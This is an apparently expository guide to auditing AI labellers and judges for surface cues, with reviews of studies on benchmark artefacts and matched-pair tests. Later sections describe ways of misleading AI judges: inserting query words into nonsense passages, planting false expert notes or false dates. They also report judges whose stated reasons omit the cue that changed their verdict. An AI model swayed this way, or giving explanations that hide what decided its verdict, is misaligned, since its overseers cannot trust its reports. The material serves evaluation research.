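The auditor shuffles the labels and repeats the whole analysis many times to see what scores can arise by chance. The shuffling has to preserve the structure of the data. Each TruthfulQA pair has one true and one false answer, so Namjoo and colleagues swapped the two labels in randomly chosen pairs. Over 10,000 shuffles, the AUC averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017. The real value of 0.715 is almost 13 standard deviations above that average. Shuffling can also expose errors in the code, since an AUC well above 0.5 on shuffled labels usually means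 that label information has leaked into a feature.

The result also needs an interval. Namjoo and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole groups of related items at random, with replacement, and recalculates the AUC for each draw. Drawing single items instead would treat related texts as independent evidence and usually make the interval too narrow. These are some of their results:

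| Dataset | What the label records | Texts | Accuracy | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Whether an answer is made up | 20,000 | 94.4% | 0.973 (0.970–0.975) |
| MedHallu | Whether a medical answer is made up | 20,000 | 74.2% | 0.821 (0.816–0.826) |
| TruthfulQA | Whether an answer is true | 1,580 | 68.9% | 0.715 (0.688–0.738) |
| MultiNLI | Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise | 6,692 | 62.2% | 0.641 (0.628–0.655) |
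| SNLI | Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise | 6,607 | 55.8% | 0.591 (0.578–0.605) |
| OpenBookQA | Whether an answer to a science question is correct | 2,000 | 75.0% | 0.542 (0.529–0.554) |
| PIQA | Which solution to an everyday physical problem works | 3,676 | 50.2% | 0.509 (0.501–0.515) |
| RTE | Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise | 277 | 48.7% | 0.500 (0.435–0.571) |

The last two rows show why an auditor should look at both the AUC and the interval. The result for PIQA is statistically significant, but an AUC of 0.509 is too small to matter for most purposes. RTE's AUC of exactly 0.500 doesn't rule out a cue, because with only 277 texts the interval is wide enough to include a stronger cue than the one in OpenBookQA.

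### Finding the cue

Once the classifier beats chance, the auditor can remove features and refit it to see which ones matter. Removing related features together is better, because one may stand in for another. On TruthfulQA, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, yet removing the feature for an opening negation lowered the AUC only from 0.715 to 0.714. The AUC barely changed because an answer that starts with "No" also has a higher count of negation words. Removing the count alone lowered the AUC to 0.641, and removing both features lowered it to 0.592.

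Namjoo and colleagues then tested single words. "No" appeared in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. Removing "no" from the list of negation words lowered the AUC to 0.660. Adding 13 more negative words, such as "without" and "unable", made almost no difference, so the original list was probably long enough.

Negation is therefore the main cue in TruthfulQA, though the other features also contribute, since the AUC without negation is 0.592. The cue is partly legitimate because the questions are about misconceptions and the truthful answer is often "no", as it is to the question of whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

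Another way to look for the cue is to compare the weights the classifier gives to each feature. *Listening Between the Lines* (2025) did this in a study of how podcasts frame their subjects, with separate classifiers for the human labels and the model's labels. Sentiment and toxicity mattered more for predicting the human labels, while counts of parts of speech, such as pronouns, mattered more for predicting the model's. This is only weak evidence that the model relies on surface form, because the classifiers were only 30% to 60% accurate and the sample consisted of 270 texts that the model had labelled incorrectly. Feature weights from such classifiers can at best suggest what to test next.

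### Answer length in tests for hallucination

Namjoo and colleagues found the strongest cue in HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported). ChatGPT was asked to write the hallucinated answers, and a filtering step then selected the difficult ones, as *HaluEval* (2023) explains. In the question-answering part, the hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.

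The six features predicted these labels with an AUC of 0.973. Without the three features for word count, word length and word variety, the AUC fell to 0.544, while removing negation or hedging changed almost nothing. A single rule that labels every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3% of the time. HaluEval's filter was meant to make the test hard, but it didn't remove answer length, the most obvious cue. Turner and Kurzeja advise against using HaluEval at all.

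The same problem affects HaluBench, which took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval with their original labels. On those items, the six features reached an AUC of 0.971. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) used HaluBench to compare methods for scoring hallucinations and described it as real-world prompts and responses. The methods needed longer texts, so the researchers dropped answers of fewer than three tokens, which left 9,616 items. Because the correct answers from HaluEval are so short, this step probably removed far more correct answers than hallucinated ones. An auditor should find out where a dataset's items came from and run the baseline on each source separately.

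The cue is less obvious in MedHallu, which pairs the conclusion of a medical paper with a false answer written by a model. The six features reached an AUC of 0.821 and word count alone only 0.710, so trimming the answers to equal length would not remove the whole cue. Because the true and false answers come from different kinds of author, almost any difference in style between them could reveal the label.

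Length can also distort labels that a formula assigns. Researchers often mark a model's answer as correct or hallucinated with ROUGE, which measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) showed that ROUGE is sensitive to the length of the answer. One method for detecting hallucinations had an AUC of 0.925 against ROUGE labels but only 0.678 against labels from a language model that judged the meaning. The language model was the better labeller here, since it agreed with people far more often than ROUGE did on 200 answers that they also checked. Simple rules based on length rivalled some sophisticated detectors. Researchers should therefore report the score of a surface-only baseline next to a detector's score.

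### Inference data written by language models

SNLI allows a direct comparison of the cues left by people and by models. Proebsting and Poliak gave the original workers' instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, and collected about 134,000 training pairs from each. The labels were mostly sound. In samples of 300 pairs, the researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of those in SNLI.

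They then trained Naive Bayes, a simple method based on word counts, and BERT, a small language model, on the hypotheses that crowd workers had written for SNLI, leaving out the premises. On other human-written hypotheses, Naive Bayes was right 64% of the time and BERT 72%. On GPT-4's hypotheses, Naive Bayes was right 82% of the time and BERT 88%, although neither had trained on anything GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 apparently had many of the same habits as the crowd workers and followed them more consistently.

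In an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on GPT-4's own hypotheses did even better, at 92% and 96%, but scored only 51% and 65% on the human-written hypotheses. A baseline trained on one dataset may therefore understate the cues in another, so the auditor should train it on the labels under audit.

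The cues in the model-written datasets were also concentrated in fewer words. Using only the ten most informative words, Naive Bayes got more than 60% right on each of the three model-written datasets, but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's data, usually to contradict a caption about some other activity. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" in the same way.

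Some of the words that predicted the labels came from the prompt. In Mistral's data, 99% of the hypotheses containing the capitalised word "There" were entailments, and the prompt's example of an entailment began with that word. Two of the words that predicted the neutral label in Llama's data, "Someone" and "catch", also appeared in the prompt's neutral example. When a model has written the texts, the examples in its prompt are a good source of features for the list.

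## Telling a shortcut from an easy task

Surface features can predict correct labels very well. For example, most refusals contain an apology, and the truthful answer to a TruthfulQA question is often "No". These features could therefore predict the labels of even a model that never made a mistake. To find out whether a model relies on a cue too much, the auditor needs to know how well the same cue predicts blind human labels, meaning labels from people who cannot see the model's labels.

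### Comparing with human labels

Excess predictability is how much better a surface-only baseline predicts the model's labels than it predicts blind human labels on the same items. In the invented example, suppose people label all 2,000 answers correctly. They mark 560 of the 800 answers with an apology as refusals, and 1,020 of the other 1,200 as not refusals. The rule "apology means refusal" therefore matches 1,580 human labels, or 79%. It matches 90% of the model's labels, so excess predictability is 11 percentage points.

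The 11 points come entirely from the 300 answers on which the model and the people disagree. The model's label follows the apology rule in 260 of them, and the human label follows it in the other 40. The difference of 220 answers is 11% of 2,000.

Errors unrelated to the cue would instead lower excess predictability. If the model had mislabelled a random 15% of the answers, the apology rule would match only about 70% of its labels, and excess predictability would be about −9 points. A result near zero is weak evidence that a model does not use the cue, because random errors may be offsetting the effect of a shortcut.

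Human errors can also create a false alarm. Suppose the model were perfect but people mislabelled a random 10% of the answers. The rule would match 79% of the model's labels and about 73% of the human ones, an excess of 6 points even though the model used no shortcut. Using the majority label of three people who make such errors independently would reduce the excess to less than 2 points.

If the auditor uses a trained classifier instead of a fixed rule, they should fit it separately to each set of labels, using the same features, items and folds. Training it only on the model's labels would bias the comparison, because the classifier would be fitted to one set and not the other. The auditor should also compare AUC or kappa, because the two sets may contain different shares of each label. In the invented example, the rule has an AUC of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.79 for the model's labels, and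 an AUC of 0.78 and a kappa of 0.56 for the human labels.

Human labels usually cover only a sample, so the result needs a confidence interval. For a random sample of 200 of the invented answers, the 95% interval would be about ±5 percentage points.

Sometimes the cue is stronger in the human labels. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.73 between essay length and human scores, compared with a median of 0.42 for language models' scores. Length still correlated with the human scores at 0.64 after controlling for the median model score. This comparison cannot show whether the longer essays were better in ways the models missed or the human raters rewarded length itself.

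### Regressing the difference on the cue

When the labels are scores, a regression can measure how much more the model responds to the cue than people do:

model score − human score = a + b × cue

The slope b is how many points the model's score rises, relative to the human score, for each additional unit of the cue. If people and the model respond equally to length, b is zero, even if length strongly predicts both sets of scores.

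*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates this on simulated data. The simulation contains 120 short requests by learners of English, scored from 0 to 5 by three human raters and three language models. Kishore added a length bonus to the models' scores but not to the human scores. The usual checks missed the bonus, because the models' average score correlated with the human average at 0.88 and the two sets had almost the same mean.

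The regression gave a slope of 0.23 points per standard deviation of length (9.5 words), with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.32. This shows that the method can find a bias that agreement measures miss. Kishore introduced the bias, so the result is not evidence that real models have it.

The same regression works for yes-or-no labels if a refusal counts as 1 and any other answer as 0. In the invented example, the model marks 87.5% of the answers with an apology as refusals and the people mark 70%, so the model is 17.5 points higher. For answers without an apology, the model is 6.7 points lower (8.3% against 15%). The slope is the gap between these two differences, about 24 points. Random human errors inflate the slope too. If people mislabelled 10% of the answers at random, their errors would add about 11 points.

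A slope can also appear because the model uses a narrower range of scores than people do. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. A model that avoids extreme scores rates weak essays too high and strong essays too low. If strong essays tend to be longer, the model's score minus the human score falls with length, even if the model doesn't penalize length.

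Standardising both sets of scores first solves this problem, because it gives them the same spread. If length is standardised too, the slope equals the correlation between the model's scores and length minus the correlation between the human scores and length. In Kishore's simulation, that is 0.56 − 0.38 = 0.18.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares the correlation between human and model scores before and after controlling for response length. A large drop would mean that much of the agreement depends on length, though people may have had good reasons to prefer the longer responses.

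*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) tries to predict which summaries are easy for people to judge but hard for models. The predictors include word counts, the number of negations and how much each summary shortens its source. An auditor can use this method to test many cues at once.

### Sentiment and perceived ideology

Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, made a similar comparison with news articles, examining whether an article's sentiment towards a topic affects its label (left, centre or right) and whether this depends on who assigns the label. Sentiment is not strictly a surface feature, since measuring it takes some understanding, but a labelling model can rely on it too heavily in the same way.

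The articles came from AllSides, an organisation whose experts rate the political leaning of news. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each article's sentiment towards its topics. Chatterjee kept these scores fixed and changed only the source of the ideology labels. The labels came from the AllSides experts, Llama, GPT-4o-mini, or a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 2,000 expert-labelled articles.

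Chatterjee estimated the effects with double machine learning. One model predicts the sentiment from an article's topics, and another predicts the ideology label from the same topics. A regression then relates the parts of the sentiment and the label that the topics do not explain. This adjusts for the choice of topics but not for the news outlet, the author or other features of the article, so calling the result a causal effect requires strong assumptions.

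The ideology scale runs from 0 (left) to 2 (right). When sentiment towards Donald Trump was one standard deviation more positive, the experts' labels were 0.043 further right. The difference was 0.086 for the untuned GPT-4o-mini, 0.106 for Llama, and 0.045 for the fine-tuned model. Llama also measured the sentiment, which could have increased its 0.106 estimate, but this does not explain the result for GPT-4o-mini.

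For Trump, the untuned models' effects were 2.0 and 2.5 times the experts', so Chatterjee's description of the inflation as roughly two- to threefold is about right for that topic. For the five other topics with significant effects in all four sets of labels, the untuned models' effects were only 1.1 to 1.5 times the experts'. All four sets agreed on the direction of the effect for these six topics, so a researcher using the untuned models' labels would have found the right direction but overstated the size, especially for Trump.

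An earlier version of the paper, in the proceedings of a July 2026 conference, drew a different conclusion about fine-tuning. It covered 1,265 articles and combined topics into groups. The fine-tuned model's labels showed significant effects for three groups, while the experts' labels showed none. Chatterjee interpreted this as a shortcut the model had learned through fine-tuning. The conference paper mentions that the dataset had since grown but does not analyse the additional articles, so the version with 9,830 articles is the later one. In that version, fine-tuning brings the effects close to those in the experts' labels.

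The later version is more reliable because it has almost eight times as many articles. The earlier one also relied too much on which effects were significant. For the group of topics on foreign affairs and climate, the fine-tuned model's effect was −0.013 and significant, while the experts' was −0.014 and not significant. These estimates are nearly identical, so they are no evidence of a shortcut. For two other groups the estimates had opposite signs, but the samples were small. An auditor should test the difference between the two effects instead of checking which one is significant.

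### Correct labels that are easy to guess

Excess predictability is useful for finding cues that lead to wrong labels. It would miss the problem in HaluEval, where the long answers are mostly hallucinations and the short ones are mostly correct. Blind readers would probably assign most of the same labels, so answer length would predict their labels about as well as it predicts the reference labels. The reference labels would still be a poor test of whether a system can recognise hallucinations.

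Chen and colleagues propose a measure for this problem, which they call validation power:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − the best surface-only predictor's agreement with the labels

Both terms use agreement corrected for chance. The best predictor comes from a small family that the auditor fixes in advance. If validation power is near zero, high agreement with the labels is not evidence that a system understands the construct, because a system can agree with them as well as people do without understanding it.

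In the invented example, the people agree with the model's labels at a kappa of 0.68 and the apology rule agrees at 0.79, so validation power is −0.11. A program that only searched for apologies would score higher on these labels than a person who made no mistakes.

For public datasets, Chen and colleagues measured only how well surface features predict the labels. Without a figure for human agreement, their results show how easy the labels are to guess but not the validation power. They tested predictors that saw one answer at a time and predictors that compared two answers to the same request:

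| Dataset | One answer at a time (kappa) | Pairs (kappa) | Pairs (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |
| MT-Bench | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |

Chen and colleagues argue that the problem shows up only in the results for pairs, but they compare raw accuracy for pairs with kappa for single answers. When both are measured by kappa, the labels were easier to guess from pairs than from single answers in two datasets and harder in the other two.

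Their advice to test the labels in the form people will use is still sound. For example, if the preferred answer is always the shorter of the two but lengths vary widely between requests, a predictor given one answer at a time may miss the pattern.

RewardBench also shows how an attempt to remove a cue can reverse it. It was designed to stop systems from scoring well by choosing longer answers, but Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of its pairs.

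### What weak and strong baselines leave open

A partial-input baseline that performs no better than chance does not prove that a dataset is free of cues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis of SNLI examples, so that the label depended on the combination. Word A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis contained B, neutral if it contained D, and contradiction if it contained F. When the data contained only these code words, a system that saw just the premise or just the hypothesis could not predict the label better than chance, but one that saw both could get every label right without understanding language.

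They also found a weaker pattern of this kind in the real SNLI data. A classifier given only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, cutting its errors by about 15%. For example, the noun "camera" helped it label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because people in the captions often smile at cameras. Some of the gain may be legitimate, since the noun is part of the evidence, but a single noun is rarely enough to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

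Low excess predictability has the same limitation, because it covers only the features that the auditor tested.

A strong baseline can also mislead, because a system that could use a cue may still be using the rest of the text. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested a language model trained on SNLI with all its cues. They chose items that simpler classifiers had labelled correctly, mostly by using cues, and rewrote the premise to change the correct label while keeping the hypothesis the same.

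One hypothesis was that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, so the hypothesis contradicted it. In the new premise the ox was carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis followed. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

The model got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items right, compared with 91% on the original test. It was right at least 76% of the time for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. On 300 items from a related dataset, it got about 75% right. The model clearly used the premise, although cues in the hypothesis may have caused some of its errors.

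Excess predictability can show that a model gives a cue too much weight, but not that it ignores everything else. The labelling model in the invented example correctly labels 160 answers that break the apology rule, so it does more than look for apologies.

### When people use the same cue

The comparison works only if the human labels depend less on the cue than the model's labels do. In the invented example, if people made exactly the same mistakes as the model, the apology rule would match 90% of both sets of labels, and excess predictability would be zero. ChatGPT and the human raters in the speed-dating study did share a mistake, as both treated negation as a sign of rejection.

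People also differ in how strongly they respond to a cue. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed human ratings of hateful, toxic or offensive language in four datasets, using a regression on text features, annotator characteristics and combinations of the two. In two datasets, particular kinds of words helped predict the ratings regardless of who the annotator was. In one of these, a set of 1,500 Reddit comments, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

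Hateful words often make a comment offensive, so responding to them is not necessarily a mistake. But the number of references to national, religious or political groups also helped predict the ratings of the Reddit comments. Maurer and colleagues warn that a moderation system should not react to every text that mentions Muslims or Jews. If a labelling model reacted this way and the human annotators did too, excess predictability could fail to reveal the problem.

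The choice of annotators therefore affects the result. An auditor would find less excess reliance on hateful words by comparing a model with the older annotators of the Reddit comments than with the younger ones. To detect a cue that everyone relies on, the auditor needs evidence that does not depend on anyone's reading of the text, such as whether two people on a speed date exchanged contact details. Where no such evidence exists, the auditor can change the cue and check whether the model's label changes too.

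## Changing the cue while the content stays the same

A cue can predict a model's labels even if the model never uses it. To find out whether an apology in an answer affects the label, the auditor has to change only the apology and have the model label the answer again.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show how much this can matter, using 311 logs of an agent playing text games. The benchmark's builders had planted an error at one step of each log, and language models acting as judges had to name that step. In 310 of the logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time.

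Xu and Gao moved this cue by adding plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Smaller models that they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels started with almost perfect scores and lost between 31 and 99 points. The cue was equally available to all the models, but only the fine-tuned ones depended on it heavily. Claude Sonnet 5's 9-point loss is weak evidence of dependence, because a simple classifier that had no information about where the reasoning stopped also lost 9 points.

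### Building matched pairs

A matched pair is an original item and a copy that differs only in the cue. In the invented example, the auditor randomly picks 200 of the 1,200 answers that contain no apology and adds "I'm sorry for the wait." to the start of each. The labelling model then labels the new versions with the same codebook, prompt and settings. Apologising for a delay isn't declining anything, so the correct label stays the same. The auditor doesn't need to know that label, so they can run the test before anyone has labelled by hand.

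Labels can also change for other reasons. A model may label the same text differently on two runs, and any added sentence might affect a few borderline cases. The auditor therefore has the model label the originals a second time, and then label a control version that starts with "Thank you for your patience." This control edit has the same length and position as the apology. Suppose the invented results are:

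| Version of the 200 answers | Labelled refusal | Labels that differ from the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Original, first run | 17 | – |
| Original, second run | 17 | 4 (2%) |
| With the control sentence | 18 | 7 (3.5%) |
| With the apology | 115 | 102 (51%) |

The apology changes 51% of the labels and the control sentence changes 3.5%, so the effect of the apology is 47.5 percentage points. The auditor should report the share of labels that change as well as the totals, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the second run, four labels changed but the number of refusals stayed at 17.

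To compute a confidence interval, the auditor uses a cluster bootstrap that resamples each answer together with all its versions. Here the 95% interval would be about ±7 points. If several answers respond to the same request, the auditor should resample requests instead. Xu and Gao similarly grouped logs of the same task.

In the original labels, the model marked answers with an apology as refusals 79 percentage points more often than answers without one, partly because answers with an apology are more often real refusals. The content stays the same within each matched pair, so the 47.5-point difference there comes from the apology alone.

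Adding a cue may have a different effect from removing it, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE*. The auditor should therefore also delete the apology from a sample of the 800 answers that have one.

When the cue is the wording of one passage, paraphrasing a different passage can serve as the control. Xu and Gao paraphrased the step that contained the error and, separately, the step before it. Each paraphrase changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 by less than 2 points, so these two models were not relying on the exact wording.

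Some cues, such as a quality score or a reviewer's note, sit next to the item instead of in it. For these, *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) lists four versions to compare: one with the field removed, and three with it attached to the right option, a wrong option, or every option. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) adds a placebo, a credible-looking badge that carries no information.

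Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, used repeated runs and a placebo to test judges that could run code and query databases. Each judge assessed every item three times without a note and three times with one, and the majority verdict from each set of three was used. The note falsely reported that an expert had already found the work complete or incomplete, whichever contradicted the judge's first verdict. It overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had originally got right.

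In a separate test with one of the judges, a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length, so it was the note's claim that swayed the judge rather than the extra text. Access to the evidence did not prevent the errors.

### Edits that change the meaning

The main risk in a matched-pair test is that the edit also changes the correct label, in which case a model that changes its label is right to do so.

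Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied a closely related problem using the same cue as the invented example. They asked 11 models which of two chatbot answers was safer. In one test, the answers were identical except that one began with an apology, so only a tie counted as correct. With GPT-4 Turbo, the apologetic version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points. Command R chose the version without the apology more often, by a margin of 49 points, and Command R Plus rated nearly every pair a tie.

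The added sentence, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this," is both an apology and a refusal, and a reader could reasonably consider an answer slightly safer if it disowns its harmful content. The sentence would be useless for auditing refusal labels, because it states what those labels record.

The effect was smaller when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to one of two answers that already differed, with win rates moving by at most 15 points. An apology has more influence when nothing else separates the answers, so the first test overstates how much it would distort an ordinary comparison.

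People who cannot see the model's labels should read a sample of the pairs to catch edits that change the meaning. Xu and Gao had 60 of their paraphrases checked this way. Of these, 56 were equivalent to the original and four differed slightly.

A program can add or delete a fixed phrase, but changing a text's length or tone usually means asking a language model to rewrite it, and the model may also correct typos or tidy the formatting. Reber and colleagues met this problem when they studied reward models, which score answers during chatbot training, and they address it by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of a positive tone, they have a model rewrite a positive text as a negative one, then rewrite the result as a positive one. They compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original. The typos are corrected in both rewrites, so they no longer affect the comparison.

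Rewriting twice works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the effect of the tone. The second assumption is doubtful for yes-or-no labels, because a small side effect may change the label of a borderline item but not that of a clear one. Rewriting twice also doesn't help if the rewriter removes information that the label depends on.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten passages, then asked four other models how relevant the passages were to a search query. All four gave the shorter versions lower labels, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a bias against short passages. But the shortening may also have removed relevant content. They relied on Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to confirm that its summaries kept the meaning, and an accurate summary can still omit the detail that answers the query,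 in which case a lower label would be correct.

The auditor can also reverse the test by keeping the cue and changing the content so that the correct label changes. Srikanth and Rudinger did this with the hypothesis about the girl and her ox. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) changed only a date. The judges had to flag answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. If the question concerned a date before the replacement, the same answer was correct. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old standard whatever the date, so its high detection rate did not come from checking whether the standard was current.

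Shah and colleagues also included older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. They matched these to the replaced standards on date and title, but not on the similarity between the older and newer abstracts. Among pairs with nearly identical titles, the median abstract similarity was 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for updates. The judges mostly told the two groups apart, but they may have relied on this difference to do so. Shah and colleagues discovered the imbalance only after the runs. An auditor can catch such an imbalance before running the judges by testing whether a surface-only baseline separates the groups.

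### Query words in search results

In labels for search relevance, the obvious cue is the presence of the query's words. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from nine models with existing labels from trained assessors for 4,222 passages retrieved for 129 queries. The labels ranged from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The most capable models agreed with the assessors about as well as people had agreed with one another in earlier studies.

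However, most models labelled more passages relevant than the assessors did. With the shortest of three prompts, GPT-4 labelled 53% of the passages relevant, compared with 33% for the assessors. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, and those it correctly rejected contained 69%. This is only a correlation, and passages that share more words with the query may also be harder to judge.

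Alaofi and colleagues built passages that could not be relevant by stringing together 100 random English words and inserting the query at a random position. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these nonsense passages perfectly relevant. It made this mistake less often with the two longer prompts, or when the query's words were scattered through the passage one by one. GPT-4o, a newer model, made it much less often.

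The experiment did not include a control that inserted unrelated words, but another of the researchers' tests partly fills this gap. It used nonsense passages that began with a sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer. GPT-4 and all but one of the other larger models gave every such passage a 0. Adding a sentence was therefore not enough to mislead GPT-4, but adding the query's words often was.

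Alaofi and colleagues also inserted queries into real passages that both the model and the assessors had rejected. These fooled the models more often, but most of the new labels were 1, which means the passage seems related to the query but doesn't answer it. A passage that contains the query arguably fits that description. The nonsense passages are better evidence, because they aren't perfectly relevant under any reading of the scale.

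Agreement with the assessors only roughly predicted which models would fail. Across all combinations of model and prompt, Cohen's kappa had a correlation of −0.68 with the average error on the doctored passages. Combinations with better agreement usually made smaller errors, but the shortest prompt did well on kappa and badly on this test. Alaofi and colleagues add that matching words also influence human assessors.

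A relevant passage usually shares both words and meaning with the query. Yu and colleagues separated the two by placing one of three sentences before passages that people and models had both rejected. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentences were:

| Inserted sentence | Query words | Answers the query |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger throughout their lives | No | Yes |
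| A statement that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping | Yes | No |
| The query itself | Yes | No |

The four models were small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their results differed a good deal. When the cue was the query itself, Gemma labeled most of the irrelevant passages perfectly relevant, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant. When the cue was the sentence about word grouping, Gemma gave labels about as high as it gave for a real answer, while Qwen mostly gave 0.

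Unlike the other two, the first sentence answers the query, so the correct label should rise. Most models gave these passages a 1 or a 2. A 2 seems about right for one useful sentence in front of an irrelevant passage, though Yu and colleagues take these labels as a failure to recognise meaning without matching words. In the prompt that Alaofi and colleagues used, a 2 covers an answer hidden among extraneous material, and a 3 requires the passage to be dedicated to the query. Gemma's result is clearer, since the model gave similar labels to sentences that answered the query and sentences that only contained the query's words.

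### False labels for date and source

A model can also respond to a text's stated origin. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) reports that models judged identical political statements from Austria more positively when they carried the name of the Green or Social Democratic party, and more negatively when they carried the name of the conservative or far-right party. In an earlier experiment with human coders, only the names of the Greens and the far-right party had an effect.

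Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, attached false dates to pairs of answers and asked a model which was better. The question and both answers stayed the same. In one condition, a sentence after the answers stated that the first dated from 2025 and the second from 1950, and in the other condition the dates were swapped. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of 100 pairs when it had the recent date, and in 42% when it had the old one. The difference is the verdict shift rate:

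verdict shift rate = 72% − 42% = 30 percentage points

They define this rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but calculate it as the net difference. The real share can be higher, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. A net shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and to false labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each judge also had to give a brief reason for its choice. The acknowledgement rate is the share of these reasons that mention the false label. These are the results for the stories:

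| Judge | Date: verdict shift (points) | Date: reasons that mention it | Education: verdict shift (points) | Education: reasons that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Source labels had smaller effects on most judges. Stories labelled as human-written did better than stories labelled as written by a language model, by 7 to 45 points, and at most 1.5% of the reasons mentioned the source. Gender labels moved verdicts by no more than 6 points in either direction, and ethnicity labels had similarly small effects. With 100 pairs, differences of that size could easily be noise.

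Some of these labels could be legitimate evidence for the factual questions. An explanation from 1950 might be out of date, so a judge that cannot verify every statement has some reason to prefer a recent one. This argument is much weaker for short stories, where the largest shifts occurred.

Reading the reasons would have been a poor way to find these effects. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on the stories shifted by 71 points with the date, but none of its reasons mentioned a date. If a date decides at least 71 verdicts in 100, complete reasons would mention it often. A low acknowledgement rate is not always suspicious, though, because the rate covers all the pairs and a judge need not mention a label that did not affect its choice.

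A model's reasons can also mention a cue that barely affects its verdicts. On the factual questions, Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, yet swapping the labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. An auditor who searched the reasons for suspicious words would have flagged ethnicity, which had almost no measurable effect, and missed the much larger effect of dates on the story verdicts. Mentioning a cue didn't prevent a shift either. Gemma and Qwen referred to the date in about half of their reasons on the factual questions, and their verdicts still moved by 37 and 32 points.

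A reader can learn more from a full log of a judge's work than from a one-sentence reason. Brown and colleagues used another model to classify how the expert's false note had changed each verdict. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion, and then gave the note's verdict anyway. Somebody reading the log could spot this, but Brown and colleagues still needed the runs without the note to establish that it caused the reversal.

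### Facts that a model remembers

A name can be a different kind of cue, because it may lead a model to facts that are not in the text. Wang and Song tested this memory shortcut using the names of 995 people whose biographies were among the most viewed on English Wikipedia. They paired each celebrity's name with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single small edit, and an unrelated made-up name. All the names appeared in otherwise identical short texts, so any difference between the labels for a celebrity's name and a made-up one came from the name.

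Three models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, labelled the occupation, age group, country and gender of the person in each text. Their instructions were to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer that they could not determine the label. In a separate test, the models recognised 93% to 99% of the celebrities.

Some texts contradicted the celebrity's real life, for example by giving a film star's name to a plumber in Winnipeg. On these texts, no model chose the real-life fact over the one stated. All three models would have passed an audit that used only such texts.

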